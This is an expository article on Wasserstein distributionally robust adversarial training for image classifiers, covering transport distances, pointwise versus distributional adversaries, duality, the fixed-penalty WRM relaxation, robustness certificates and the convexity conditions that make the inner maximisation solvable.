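# Tractable relaxations of Wasserstein adversarial training and their validity for large perturbations

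## Training against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to the worst data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that still work well when the data come from a somewhat different distribution than the sample suggests. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) and the workshop paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) brought it into deep learning in parallel. Both started from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, and often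 invisibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Nobody can solve the training problem as stated for neural networks, so practitioners solve a replacement, and much of the theory is about when the replacement is a valid substitute for the original.

### Moving probability mass

A model has parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights. A data point z consists of an input x, such as an image, and a label y. The loss ℓ(θ; z) grows as the model's prediction at x departs from y. For classifiers, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for a θ that makes the expected loss E_P₀[ℓ(θ; Z)] small, where P₀ is the distribution of the data. Since P₀ is unknown, training in practice uses the average loss over N examples, each with weight 1/N.

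Suppose an adversary may alter the data, and let c(z, z₀) be the transport cost of moving a data point from z₀ to z. The standard choice here is half the squared Euclidean distance, c(z, z₀) = ½‖z − z₀‖², so a move of length 1 has cost ½ and a move of length 2 has cost 2. Setting the cost to infinity whenever the two labels differ prevents the adversary from changing labels.

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs of points in which the first point follows P and the second follows Q. It describes how much probability moves from each point to every other point, and so has an average transport cost. The Wasserstein distance W_c(P, Q) is the smallest average transport cost over all couplings.

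If P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 2 on a line, and Q puts a quarter at 0 and three quarters at 2, the optimal plan moves a quarter of the mass from 0 to 2 and leaves the rest in place. Moving one unit of mass between the points has a transport cost of ½ · 2² = 2, so the plan's total cost is ¼ · 2 = 0.5. Other plans also turn P into Q but move more mass than necessary. For example, a plan could move three eighths from 0 to 2 and an eighth from 2 to 0, with a total cost of 1 because half the mass moves. The distance is defined as the minimum cost over all plans, which is 0.5 here.

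Much of the literature instead uses a family of distances W_p, of order p ≥ 1. W_p is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the move lengths, again under the best plan. In the example, it equals (¼ · 2^p)^(1/p), which is 0.5 for p = 1, 1 for p = 2, and approaches 2 as p grows. The limit W_∞ is the length of the longest move that the plan requires, however little mass makes it. A 2-Wasserstein distance of δ corresponds to an average transport cost of ρ = δ²/2 (here δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5).

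The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution that an adversary can reach from P₀ at an average transport cost of at most ρ. Distributions in it may put mass where P₀ has none. That matters for tampering, as Sinha and colleagues point out: balls built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its relatives suit the case in which the set of possible data points is fixed, and they mostly amount to giving the existing points new weights. Shift every image in a sample by a hair and the Kullback–Leibler divergence jumps to infinity, while the Wasserstein distance stays tiny. (The name Wasserstein also attaches to a distance between two single images, in which brightness moves from pixel to pixel. Here what moves is probability, and a whole image is one point.)

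The training problem is then

minimise over θ: V(ρ) = sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }.

The inner maximization gives the worst-case risk V(ρ), which is the largest expected loss over the ball. The outer minimization of this risk is over the model parameters.

Besides protecting against tampering, a small V(ρ) can limit the loss on unseen data. The training sample is a distorted copy of the true distribution, and if the true distribution lies inside the ball around the sample, V(ρ) bounds the true expected loss. Staib and Jegelka use the triangle inequality to combine the two purposes. If the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the sample, a model trained with radius δ₁ + δ₂ still has protection of size δ₂ on unseen data. For images, the difficulty is that δ₁ may have to be large. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bound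 on the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution that shrinks like N^(−1/m), where N is the number of training examples and m is the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so this factor is about 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image. Other results avoid this dependence on dimension under extra conditions on the loss and the data, but the simple argument gives almost no guarantee at this scale, and the case for using the ball in image classification rests mainly on protection against tampering.

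### Two kinds of adversary

Most work on adversarial training assumes a pointwise adversary, who may move each data point by at most ε, with no other constraint. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this problem its usual form, which is to minimise, over the model parameters θ, the average of the largest loss within distance ε of each data point. They approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient steps. Starting from a random point near the image, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the permitted region if the step has left it. After some rounds, the perturbed image replaces the original in an ordinary training update.

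A distributional adversary has only an average budget, so it can move some points much further than others. For example, ten data points might lie on a line, each at distance 2 from the classifier's decision boundary, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With δ = 1, and hence ρ = 0.5, half the squared distance moved can average at most 0.5 per point, which gives a total budget of 5. If the adversary moves every point by 1, it uses the whole budget, but no point reaches the boundary and the loss stays at zero. A pointwise adversary with ε = 1 can do no better. If the distributional adversary instead moves only one point, by √10 ≈ 3.16, it uses the same budget and makes one answer in ten wrong.

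That is still wasteful, since the point overshoots the boundary. A crossing costs only ½ · 2² = 2, so the adversary can afford two of them and has one unit left, enough to carry half of a third point across. Distributions may contain half a data point. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.25, where the pointwise adversary achieved nothing. Splitting points is a small matter in realistic samples: Staib and Jegelka show that if the loss has bounded slope, forbidding it lowers the worst case by at most that slope times the longest single move, divided by N. One may picture the distributional adversary as moving N whole points under a shared constraint,

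( (1/N) Σᵢ d(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ)^p )^(1/p) ≤ δ,

where x̃ᵢ is the tampered version of xᵢ and d is the distance between inputs.

The advantage comes entirely from differences between data points. If the loss rose at the same constant rate everywhere, an adversary with a squared transport cost would do best to spread its budget evenly, and the two adversaries would do equal damage. Real classifiers are far from that case. Some images are close to the decision boundary and need only a small perturbation, while others are already misclassified and need none. Bai and colleagues note that the budget saved on these images can be used on images farther from the boundary.

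They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. With a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm (eight of the 255 steps of pixel brightness), a strong suite of pointwise attacks left an average accuracy of 57.66%. Their distributional attack with p = 2 and the same radius left 45.46%. With a Euclidean radius of ½, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found drops of 14 to 18 percentage points on five such networks, for example from 57.05% to 42.99%. At equal radius, a perfect distributional attack must reduce accuracy at least as much as a perfect pointwise one, so the informative result is the size of the drops. Each figure is the accuracy under a particular attack, and a better attack might lower it.

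The same 2023 experiments show how much the distributional attack depends on its loss function. At radius 8/255, average accuracy was 61.32% when the attack used cross-entropy and 79.00% when it used another popular attack loss. Both versions were weaker than the pointwise attack, although in theory they had more freedom to perturb the images. Both losses reward pushing already misclassified images further, which uses up a budget shared with other images. Switching to a loss that is flat on misclassified images made the attack work.

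### Ordinary adversarial training as the ∞-Wasserstein case

The pointwise adversary is a distributional adversary of order p = ∞. A distribution lies in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the data distribution if some transport plan between the two moves no mass farther than ε. Because this limit applies to each data point separately, the worst case over the ball splits into a separate maximum for each point. This is the objective for which Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient steps.

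Staib and Jegelka prove this together with the comparison to finite p. Let T send each data point to the worst input within distance ε of it. Applying T to the data distribution gives a new distribution whose expected loss is the pointwise adversarial loss. T is also a transport plan between the two distributions, though perhaps not the optimal one. Since it moves no point more than ε, the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most ε^p. The new distribution therefore lies in the p-Wasserstein ball of radius ε for every p, and the worst-case loss over that ball is at least the pointwise adversarial loss. For p = ∞ the two are equal, because every distribution in the ball can be reached by moving points no more than ε, and T already sends each point to the worst input within that distance.

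The pointwise and ∞-Wasserstein risks at radius ε are equal for practical purposes, but a rigorous proof has to deal with some technical details. A worst input within ε may not exist, and for an arbitrary decision region, the set of points within ε of it may not be measurable, so its probability is undefined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) proves the equality for binary classification with 0-1 loss, under mild conditions on the decision region. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) treats general losses and costs, and shows that the ∞-Wasserstein risk at radius ε lies between the pointwise risk at ε and the pointwise risk at any slightly larger radius.

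The comparison extends to every pair of orders. Averages of higher powers give more weight to long moves, so W_p never decreases as p grows, as in the two-point example, where the distances are 0.5, 1 and 2. At a fixed radius δ, the ball for a smaller p therefore contains the ball for a larger p, and the worst-case risk never increases with p. The adversary is strongest at order 1 and weakest at order ∞. A model's pointwise adversarial loss is at most its worst-case loss over the 2-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, but a low pointwise adversarial loss does not guarantee a low loss over that ball, as the ten points show. These comparisons assume equal radii, since a small 2-Wasserstein ball need not contain a large ∞-Wasserstein ball.

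However, training against the stronger adversary does not always produce the better model. Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers with several methods and tested them under an iterated pointwise attack. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the budgets that their algorithm assigned to individual images moved closer to the common value of 0.1, and the models behaved more like pointwise-trained ones, as the theory predicts. But plain pointwise training with the iterated attack gave the lowest test error. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that a model may lose some pointwise performance when it is trained to resist the distributional adversary. The guarantee applies to a model whose worst-case loss is known to be low, and training may not produce one.

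### Why nobody can solve the inner problem directly

Computing V(ρ) means searching over the probability distributions in the ball. The expected loss is linear in the distribution and the ball is convex, which makes the search easier, but the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional, so a computer cannot represent an arbitrary distribution over images. Restricting the adversary to moving the N training points makes the problem finite-dimensional, with 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, coordinates for CIFAR-10. The objective is then no longer linear, because it depends on the points' positions through the network.

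The shared budget also complicates training neural networks on small batches, because the right amount to allot to one batch depends on how vulnerable all the other examples are. Staib and Jegelka store a running budget for each example. Bai and colleagues, in their 2025 training method, estimate the vulnerability of the whole set from a random tenth of it and allot each batch a share of the budget. Duality replaces the constraint with a penalty proportional to transport cost, which removes the coupling between examples and leaves a separate maximisation for each data point.

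That maximisation is hard too, because a neural network's loss is not concave in its input. Gradient ascent will reach the global maximum of a concave function, but the network's loss can have many local maxima, and gradient ascent ends at a nearby one. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a common piecewise linear type.

Mądry and colleagues found the loss landscape more tractable than NP-hardness suggests. For individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they restarted the gradient attack from 100,000 random points in the permitted region. The local maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points would be, and in nearly perpendicular directions, but their loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst network one could construct. The evidence suggests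 that other gradient attacks will find about as much loss as this one did. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, isolated maxima with higher loss may still exist, and a guarantee against every adversary would have to rule them out.

On top of all this comes the outer minimisation over θ, which is non-convex as well. Ordinary training shares that difficulty and usually copes.

### Relaxations, heuristics and four questions

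The original problem is intractable, so every practical method replaces it with a relaxation or a heuristic. A relaxation is a replacement problem with a proven relation to the original, for instance that its value is never below V(ρ). A heuristic may work well, but it has no such proven relation, or has one only under conditions that do not hold in the case at hand.

A safety claim needs a certificate, which is a number proven to be at least as large as the worst-case risk. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a survey, describes two common ways of making the inner problem concave: restricting the adversary to a finite set of ready-made attacks, and adding a regularising term. The first can underestimate the worst-case risk but never overestimate it, because the maximum over a few candidates cannot exceed the full maximum. The same is true of any concrete attack.

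Four questions about any such replacement are easy to run together:

1. Is the bound true? That is, does the inequality hold, for this loss and this radius?
2. Is it tight, or does it lie far above the actual worst-case risk?
3. Can anyone compute it for a network of realistic size?
4. Does training on it converge?

The example of ten points on a line shows that a bound can be valid, tight or easy to compute without being all three. The worst-case risk there was 0.25. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the constant 1 is a valid bound that requires no computation, but it is too loose to be useful. Training on it converges immediately because its gradient is zero. An attack that moves two whole points across the boundary gives 0.2, which is easy to compute and close to the worst-case risk but is not an upper bound. The worst-case risk itself is valid and perfectly tight, but it can't be worked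 out by hand for a neural network as it can for ten points on a line.

Some published methods use an upper bound on the worst-case loss that holds at every radius δ. If the loss is Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds some constant, the average loss plus that constant times δ is such a bound, though Chu describes these bounds as often conservative. Other methods replace the constant with an average of the slopes at the data points. This gives a sharper estimate, but it is accurate only as δ goes to zero and is not an upper bound.

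Adversarial training can succeed in experiments even when it is unclear whether it converges. Each parameter update uses the gradient at the worst perturbation. If the inner search stops at a local maximum that is not the global one, the update follows the gradient of a different objective, which can change from step to step. Sinha and colleagues say it is unclear whether pointwise training converges when the inner problem is non-concave. They prove convergence for their own method, which fixes the transport penalty in advance, provided that the penalty is high enough, which means a weak adversary. At low penalties, they concede, the method "becomes a heuristic like other methods". The inequality behind their certificate still holds at low penalties, but gradient ascent may underestimate the maximum it contains, in which case the computed value is no longer a certificate.

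## The dual problem and the fixed-penalty relaxation

Instead of capping the adversary's average transport cost, one can charge for it. Let γ ≥ 0 be the price per unit of cost. An adversary who moves a data point from z₀ to z gains the loss at z and pays γ times c(z, z₀), so the most it can get out of a point that starts at z₀ is

φ_γ(z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }.

Sinha and colleagues call this function the robust surrogate. It is never below the ordinary loss, because leaving the point where it is costs nothing, and it never increases as γ grows. Strong duality connects it to the worst-case risk. For every ρ > 0,

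V(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)] }.

Evaluating the left side requires a search over all distributions in the ball, while the right side requires only a search over a single number, γ, and a separate search over inputs for each data point.

### Why the equality holds

Take any distribution P in the ball and any γ ≥ 0. Reaching P costs at most ρ, so γ(ρ − W_c(P, P₀)) is not negative, and adding it to the expected loss cannot lower the total. If we add it, drop the constraint and maximise over every P, we get

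V(ρ) ≤ γρ + sup over all P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, P₀) }.

This is the usual Lagrangian step, which moves a constraint into the objective at a price.

The Wasserstein distance is a minimum over couplings, so subtracting it is the same as maximising the negative transport cost over couplings. The adversary therefore chooses P and the transport plan together, as a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z₀) in which the starting point Z₀ follows P₀ and the destination Z is free, to maximise the average of ℓ(θ; Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀).

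Each data point can now be moved independently of the others. Moving z₀ to any destination gives a penalized loss of at most φ_γ(z₀), so the average is at most E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)]. Moving every point to its best destination attains this bound, and where no best destination exists, nearly optimal ones come arbitrarily close. The supremum over all P therefore equals the average robust surrogate.

The argument so far proves only an upper bound for each γ, known as weak duality. Equality holds at the best γ because V is a concave function of the radius. To see this, suppose P₁ lies within ρ₁ of P₀ and P₂ lies within ρ₂. Any mixture of P₁ and P₂ lies within the correspondingly weighted average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and its expected loss is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*,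 base their whole proof on this concavity. A concave curve is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie on or above it, and the upper bound for a given γ is the lowest such line with slope γ. Minimising over γ therefore recovers V.

These steps don't require the loss to be convex or concave in z, and it may have any number of local maxima, because the mixing argument applies to distributions and the expected loss is linear in the distribution. For neural networks, the difficulty is in computing φ_γ, which is defined by a global maximum over inputs.

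We can check this on the ten points from the previous section, each at distance 2 from the decision boundary. Moving a point across the boundary has a transport cost of 2 and raises its loss from 0 to 1, so the surrogate is 1 − 2γ when γ is below ½ and zero otherwise. At ρ = 0.5 the dual objective is 0.5γ + max(0, 1 − 2γ), which falls until γ = ½ and rises afterwards. Its minimum is 0.25, which matches the worst-case risk we found by moving points.

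The dual formula can fail at ρ = 0. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data lie at 0 on the real line, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and ρ limits the average distance the adversary can move the data. The worst-case risk is 0 at ρ = 0 but 1 for any positive ρ, because the adversary can then move every point slightly. The dual formula gives 1 even at ρ = 0.

### The duality theorems and their conditions

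Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved an early version of the theorem for a finite sample, a norm as the transport cost, and losses made of concave pieces. Two papers removed most of these restrictions in 2016. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) allows any reference distribution, a wide class of costs, and any integrable loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) treats costs equal to distance raised to any power p ≥ 1 and constructs worst-case distributions explicitly. Zhang and colleagues later dropped the continuity conditions too. They show that the dual formula holds for all positive radii exactly when the maximum and the average can be exchanged, as in the point-by-point step above.

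Sinha and colleagues give their own proof, which assumes that the transport cost is convex. Half the squared distance satisfies this assumption, which still allows the network to be non-convex.

Two consequences of these theorems matter for training. Blanchet and Murthy show that the optimal transport plan moves mass only to maximisers of ℓ − γ*c, where γ* is the optimal penalty. If γ* is positive, the plan uses the whole budget. If γ* is zero, the budget is already large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest, so a larger radius would not change the worst-case loss. Gao and Kleywegt add that, for a sample of N points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each point to a maximiser and splits at most one point between two. This explains the half point in the earlier example.

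### Fixing the price in advance

Training at a prescribed radius ρ would require finding the best γ for every model that training passes through. Sinha and colleagues instead fix γ beforehand and minimise the average robust surrogate over θ. With γ constant, the term γρ does not affect the minimisation, so the radius drops out of the training problem. In their words, they "give up the requirement that we wish a prescribed amount ρ of robustness". In return, choosing γ above L, a bound on the curvature of the loss, makes each inner problem concave and therefore easy to solve.

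Their algorithm, WRM, draws a training example and runs gradient ascent on ℓ − γc from that point, using 15 steps in the experiments. It then updates the parameters with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed point. The ascent needs no projection step because the perturbation isn't confined to a fixed region, and each example can be perturbed independently because the examples don't share a budget.

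The radius becomes something to measure afterwards. If zᵢ* is the maximiser for data point zᵢ, the achieved radius is

ρ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ c(zᵢ*, zᵢ),

the average cost that the adversary chose to pay at price γ. For the main MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. (They charge the full squared distance there. With half of it as the cost, the same penalty would be about 0.74.) After training they computed the achieved radius and gave its square root to the competing pointwise methods as their ε, so that all the methods trained against perturbations of comparable size.

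The achieved radius depends on the model as well as on γ, so two models trained at the same γ may have faced different radii. Suppose the loss is linear with slope s. The adversary then moves each point by s/γ, at a transport cost of s²/(2γ²). At fixed γ, the radius therefore shrinks as training flattens the model, falling to a quarter when the slope halves. Sinha and colleagues saw this effect on MNIST. When they attacked networks from five training methods at the same γ, the average transport cost differed by orders of magnitude between methods and was lowest for WRM.

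### A tangent to a concave curve

V(ρ) rises from the ordinary expected loss at ρ = 0 and is concave, so each further unit of ρ raises V by at most as much as the last. For a fixed γ, the bound γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)] is a straight line in ρ whose slope is γ and whose value at ρ = 0 is the average surrogate. Whatever the choice of γ, this line is an upper bound on V(ρ) at every radius.

For a fixed γ, the line given by the average surrogate plus γρ touches the worst-case risk curve V(ρ) at the achieved radius ρ̂. Let P* be the distribution that results when every data point moves to its maximiser. The surrogate is the loss at the maximiser minus the transport penalty, so the expected loss under P* is the average surrogate plus γρ̂. Since P* lies in the ball of radius ρ̂, V(ρ̂) is at least this large, and by weak duality it cannot be larger. Conversely, the optimal γ for a given ρ is the slope of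 V at ρ, the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the budget.

A linear loss shows all of this in closed form. Let ℓ(z) = a·z with ‖a‖ = 1. For a move of length r in the direction of a, the adversary gains r and pays γr²/2, so the best length is 1/γ and the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by 1/(2γ). The bound on the increase in risk is

γρ + 1/(2γ).

The minimum over γ is at γ = 1/√(2ρ), where the bound equals √(2ρ), the true increase. At γ = 1 the achieved radius is 0.5. There the bound is exact, and elsewhere it is too high:

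| Radius ρ | True increase √(2ρ) | Bound at γ = 1 | Bound at γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.5 | 5 |

The bound is loose on both sides of the achieved radius. At ρ = 0.02 it is more than twice the true increase, because at ρ = 0 the bound is already 0.5 while the true increase is zero. For this loss, if γ is k times its optimal value, the bound on the increase is (k + 1/k)/2 times the true increase. The bound is therefore 25% too large when γ is off by a factor of two, and about five times the true increase when γ is off by a factor of ten.

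For the ten points, by contrast, V(ρ) = ρ/2 up to ρ = 2 and stays at 1 from there on. At γ = ½ the bound is exact for every ρ up to 2, because the line and the curve coincide there. But staying and crossing then give the same penalized value for every point, so the achieved radius could be anything from 0 to 2. If γ is slightly higher, no point moves, and if it is slightly lower, all ten do. An adversary with a fixed penalty may therefore never produce the worst-case distribution for ρ = 0.5, even when the bound at that radius is exact.

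Varying γ traces out the worst-case risk curve wherever it bends. Sinha and colleagues used this to test their bound, since they could not evaluate the worst-case risk directly. For many values of γ, they solved the penalised problem on test data and plotted the resulting loss against the average transport cost. On synthetic data, the bound from the single γ used in training was almost tight near the achieved radius and stayed above the measured curve elsewhere.

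### Certificates for the population and for a test set

The bound above holds for whichever distribution sits at the centre of the ball. During training that is the sample, while the quantity of interest is the worst-case risk around the true distribution P₀. Sinha and colleagues bridge the gap for losses whose absolute value never exceeds some M. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

V(ρ) ≤ γρ + (1/N) Σᵢ φ_γ(zᵢ) + ε_N(t),

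simultaneously for all models θ, all radii ρ and all penalties γ. Here V(ρ) refers to the ball around P₀, and ε_N(t) is a statistical error term. One part of it grows with the richness of the class of models, measured by how many models it takes to approximate all the others to a given accuracy. Another part grows with the confidence demanded. Both shrink like 1/√N.

The inequality holds for all θ and γ simultaneously, so it covers the parameters that training finds and allows certification at a different penalty from the one used in training. In the linear example, for a model trained at γ = 1, the bound at ρ = 2 is 2.5 with the training penalty and 2, the exact value, with γ = ½. Changing the penalty for certification requires solving the inner maximisations again, but not retraining the model.

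The theorem also avoids the dependence on data dimension that spoiled the simple argument of the previous section, because it only needs the average of the surrogate to be close to its expected value for every model in the class. The error term does depend on the number of parameters d, and it scales like √(d/N) if the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, √(d/N) is about 4.5 before any constants, and a certificate above 1 is worthless for a loss between 0 and 1. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds "may be too large" for security-critical applications, and they leave the error term out when they plot the certificate.

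They offer a more practical version for a test set. Put the test sample at the centre of the ball, and duality applies with no error term:

average pointwise loss ≤ V_test(ρ) ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set.

In the left-hand quantity, a pointwise adversary may move each test point at a transport cost of up to ρ. For the ten points at ρ = 0.5, the three quantities are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the last with γ = 1. The right-hand side bounds the damage from any changes to these examples that stay within the average budget, but it does not yet cover unseen data.

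Hoeffding's inequality gives a certificate for the population from a test set, with no term for the size of the model class. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and the model and γ are fixed before anyone looks at the test set. The surrogate φ_γ then also lies between 0 and M, and with 95% confidence its average over 10,000 test examples is at most about 0.012M below its expected value. Adding that margin to the test-set certificate gives the population certificate. This requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is not bounded in general. Like every certificate in this section, it also requires the true maximum in φ_γ.

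### Choosing the penalty

Bai and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget, but there is "no guarantee" that it is even near optimal for a given one. They use a first-order approximation in the radius instead. Their objection concerns tightness, since the bound still holds at the radius the user wants, and the linear example suggests that moderate errors in γ loosen it only slightly. But the right γ depends on the slope of V, which is unknown before training and changes as the model does.

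One response is to optimise γ instead of fixing it. For a given model, the dual objective is convex in γ, and where the achieved radius ρ̂ is unambiguous, its derivative is ρ − ρ̂. The search should therefore increase γ when ρ̂ exceeds the target radius ρ and decrease it when ρ̂ is smaller. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) minimise over the model and γ together in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*. Since every γ gives a valid bound, the bound still holds if the search stops early, though it is looser.

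Their convergence analysis requires the multiplier to stay within a finite interval, so they prove an upper bound on its optimal value. Let K be the largest slope of the loss with respect to its input, and let λ be the penalty per unit of squared distance. For a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius δ, the optimal λ is at most K/δ. A move of length r raises the loss by at most Kr and incurs a penalty of λr², so the adversary gains nothing from moves longer than K/λ. If λ exceeds K/δ, every move is therefore shorter than δ, and the perturbed distribution lies strictly inside the ball. By Blanchet and Murthy's condition, a positive λ is not optimal in that case.

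With half the squared distance as the cost, the bound becomes γ* ≤ 2K/δ. In the linear example, K = 1 and γ* = 1/δ, so the bound is too high by a factor of two. Nothing keeps γ* above L, the level at which the inner problem is sure to be concave, and once δ exceeds 2K/L, the bound forces γ* below L. Optimising γ jointly can therefore restore the wanted radius but make the inner maximisation harder, which is why Liu and colleagues smooth the inner maximum rather than rely on concavity.

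## Convexity conditions that make the inner maximisation solvable

Each training step and each certificate of the fixed-penalty relaxation requires maximising ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) over z. This problem is concave when γ exceeds L, because the downward curvature of −γc then outweighs any upward curvature of the loss.

### How high the penalty must be

Sinha and colleagues make one assumption about the loss and one about the cost. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input must be L-Lipschitz, so that ‖∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all inputs z and z′. (The model is fixed for now, so the formulas leave out θ.) The cost must be 1-strongly convex in its first argument, which means that it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least half the squared distance from the point of contact:

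c(z′, z₀) ≥ c(z, z₀) + ⟨∇c(z, z₀), z′ − z⟩ + ½‖z′ − z‖².

For half the squared Euclidean distance this is an equality.

The Lipschitz condition limits how far the loss can rise above its own tangent plane. Go from z to z′ in a straight line. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖z′ − z‖, so the loss is rising at most Lt‖z′ − z‖² faster, per unit of t, than it did at the start. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

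ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ⟨∇ℓ(z), z′ − z⟩ + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Now multiply the cost inequality by γ and subtract it from this one. With f(z) = ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀), the result is

f(z′) ≤ f(z) + ⟨∇f(z), z′ − z⟩ − ((γ − L)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

If γ exceeds L, this is the definition of (γ − L)-strong concavity. At γ = L the function is still concave, but it may have many maximisers or none.

The threshold depends on the choice of cost. The full squared distance ‖z − z₀‖² exceeds its tangent plane at any point by the squared distance from that point, so it is 2-strongly convex and the threshold falls to L/2. The experiments of Sinha and colleagues use this cost, so a penalty of 2 is enough for a curvature of up to 4. For costs that are not strongly convex, such as the squared maximum norm, the argument gives no threshold.

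A Lipschitz gradient limits curvature in both directions, but the derivation uses only the limit on upward curvature. For a concave loss, L can therefore be replaced by 0, and any positive penalty gives strong concavity. This holds for the loss −5z², for example, even though its gradient has Lipschitz constant 10. For a twice-differentiable loss, L can be replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input) over all inputs, or by 0 if that eigenvalue is negative.

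Common losses curve upwards. For example, the logistic regression loss log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), with y = ±1, is convex in x, with curvature up to ‖θ‖²/4. The threshold for the penalty is 1 for a weight vector of length 2 and 25 for one of length 10, so a penalty that suffices early in training may be too low later if the weights grow.

### A quadratic loss

Take ℓ(z) = Lz²/2 on the real line, with half the squared distance as the cost. The adversary maximises Lz²/2 − γ(z − z₀)²/2. If γ is below L, the coefficient of z² is positive, so the adversary gains without limit by moving farther out and the surrogate is infinite. At γ = L the squares cancel and leave a linear function, which is unbounded too unless z₀ = 0. Above L, setting the derivative to zero gives

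z* = γz₀/(γ − L) and φ_γ(z₀) = Lγz₀²/(2(γ − L)).

With L = 1 and z₀ = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.5, and the surrogate behaves as follows:

| Penalty γ | Maximiser z* | Transport cost | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 5,000 | 50.5 |

For this loss, the concave regime covers every radius. If the data have mean square m, the best penalty, which minimises the dual objective, is L(1 + √m/δ) for a 2-Wasserstein radius of δ. This is above L for every δ because the loss keeps growing quadratically. For a loss with bounded slope, the best penalty is at most 2K/δ by the bound in the previous section, so it falls below L once the radius is large enough.

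### What strong concavity provides

A strongly concave function has exactly one maximiser, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. With half the squared distance as the cost and a step size of 1/γ, one step of ascent takes z to z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ. Each step therefore shrinks the distance to the maximiser by a factor of at least γ/L. After 15 steps, the number WRM uses, at most 0.003% of the initial distance remains if γ = 2L. At γ = 1.1L up to 24% may remain, and at 1.01L up to 86%. (Other step sizes change these figures, but ascent still slows down near L.)

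Uniqueness also gives a simple gradient for training. Changing θ affects the surrogate directly, through the loss at z*, and indirectly, by moving z*. At the maximiser the derivative with respect to z is zero, so the indirect effect vanishes to first order, and

∇_θ φ_γ(θ; z₀) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; z*).

This is the envelope theorem, which is why WRM does not need to differentiate through the ascent steps. Where two maximisers tie, the surrogate can have a kink in θ, and the gradient at either maximiser gives the slope on only one side of it.

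Sinha and colleagues build their convergence theorem on these facts. Let F(θ) be the expected surrogate, and suppose that stochastic gradient descent runs for T steps with a suitable constant step size. Then the expected squared length of ∇F, averaged over the run, is at most

σ√(8L_φΔ/T) + 2L_θz²ε/(γ − L), where L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L).

Here σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradients, Δ bounds how far F starts above its lowest value, and ε is how far the inner ascent may fall short of the true maximum. The smoothness constants L_θθ and L_θz bound how fast the parameter gradient of the loss changes with the parameters and with the input, respectively, and a third, L_zθ, bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters.

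The first term decreases as 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. The theorem guarantees that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this point may not be a global minimum. Further training does not reduce the second term, so the inner ascent has to be accurate enough from the start.

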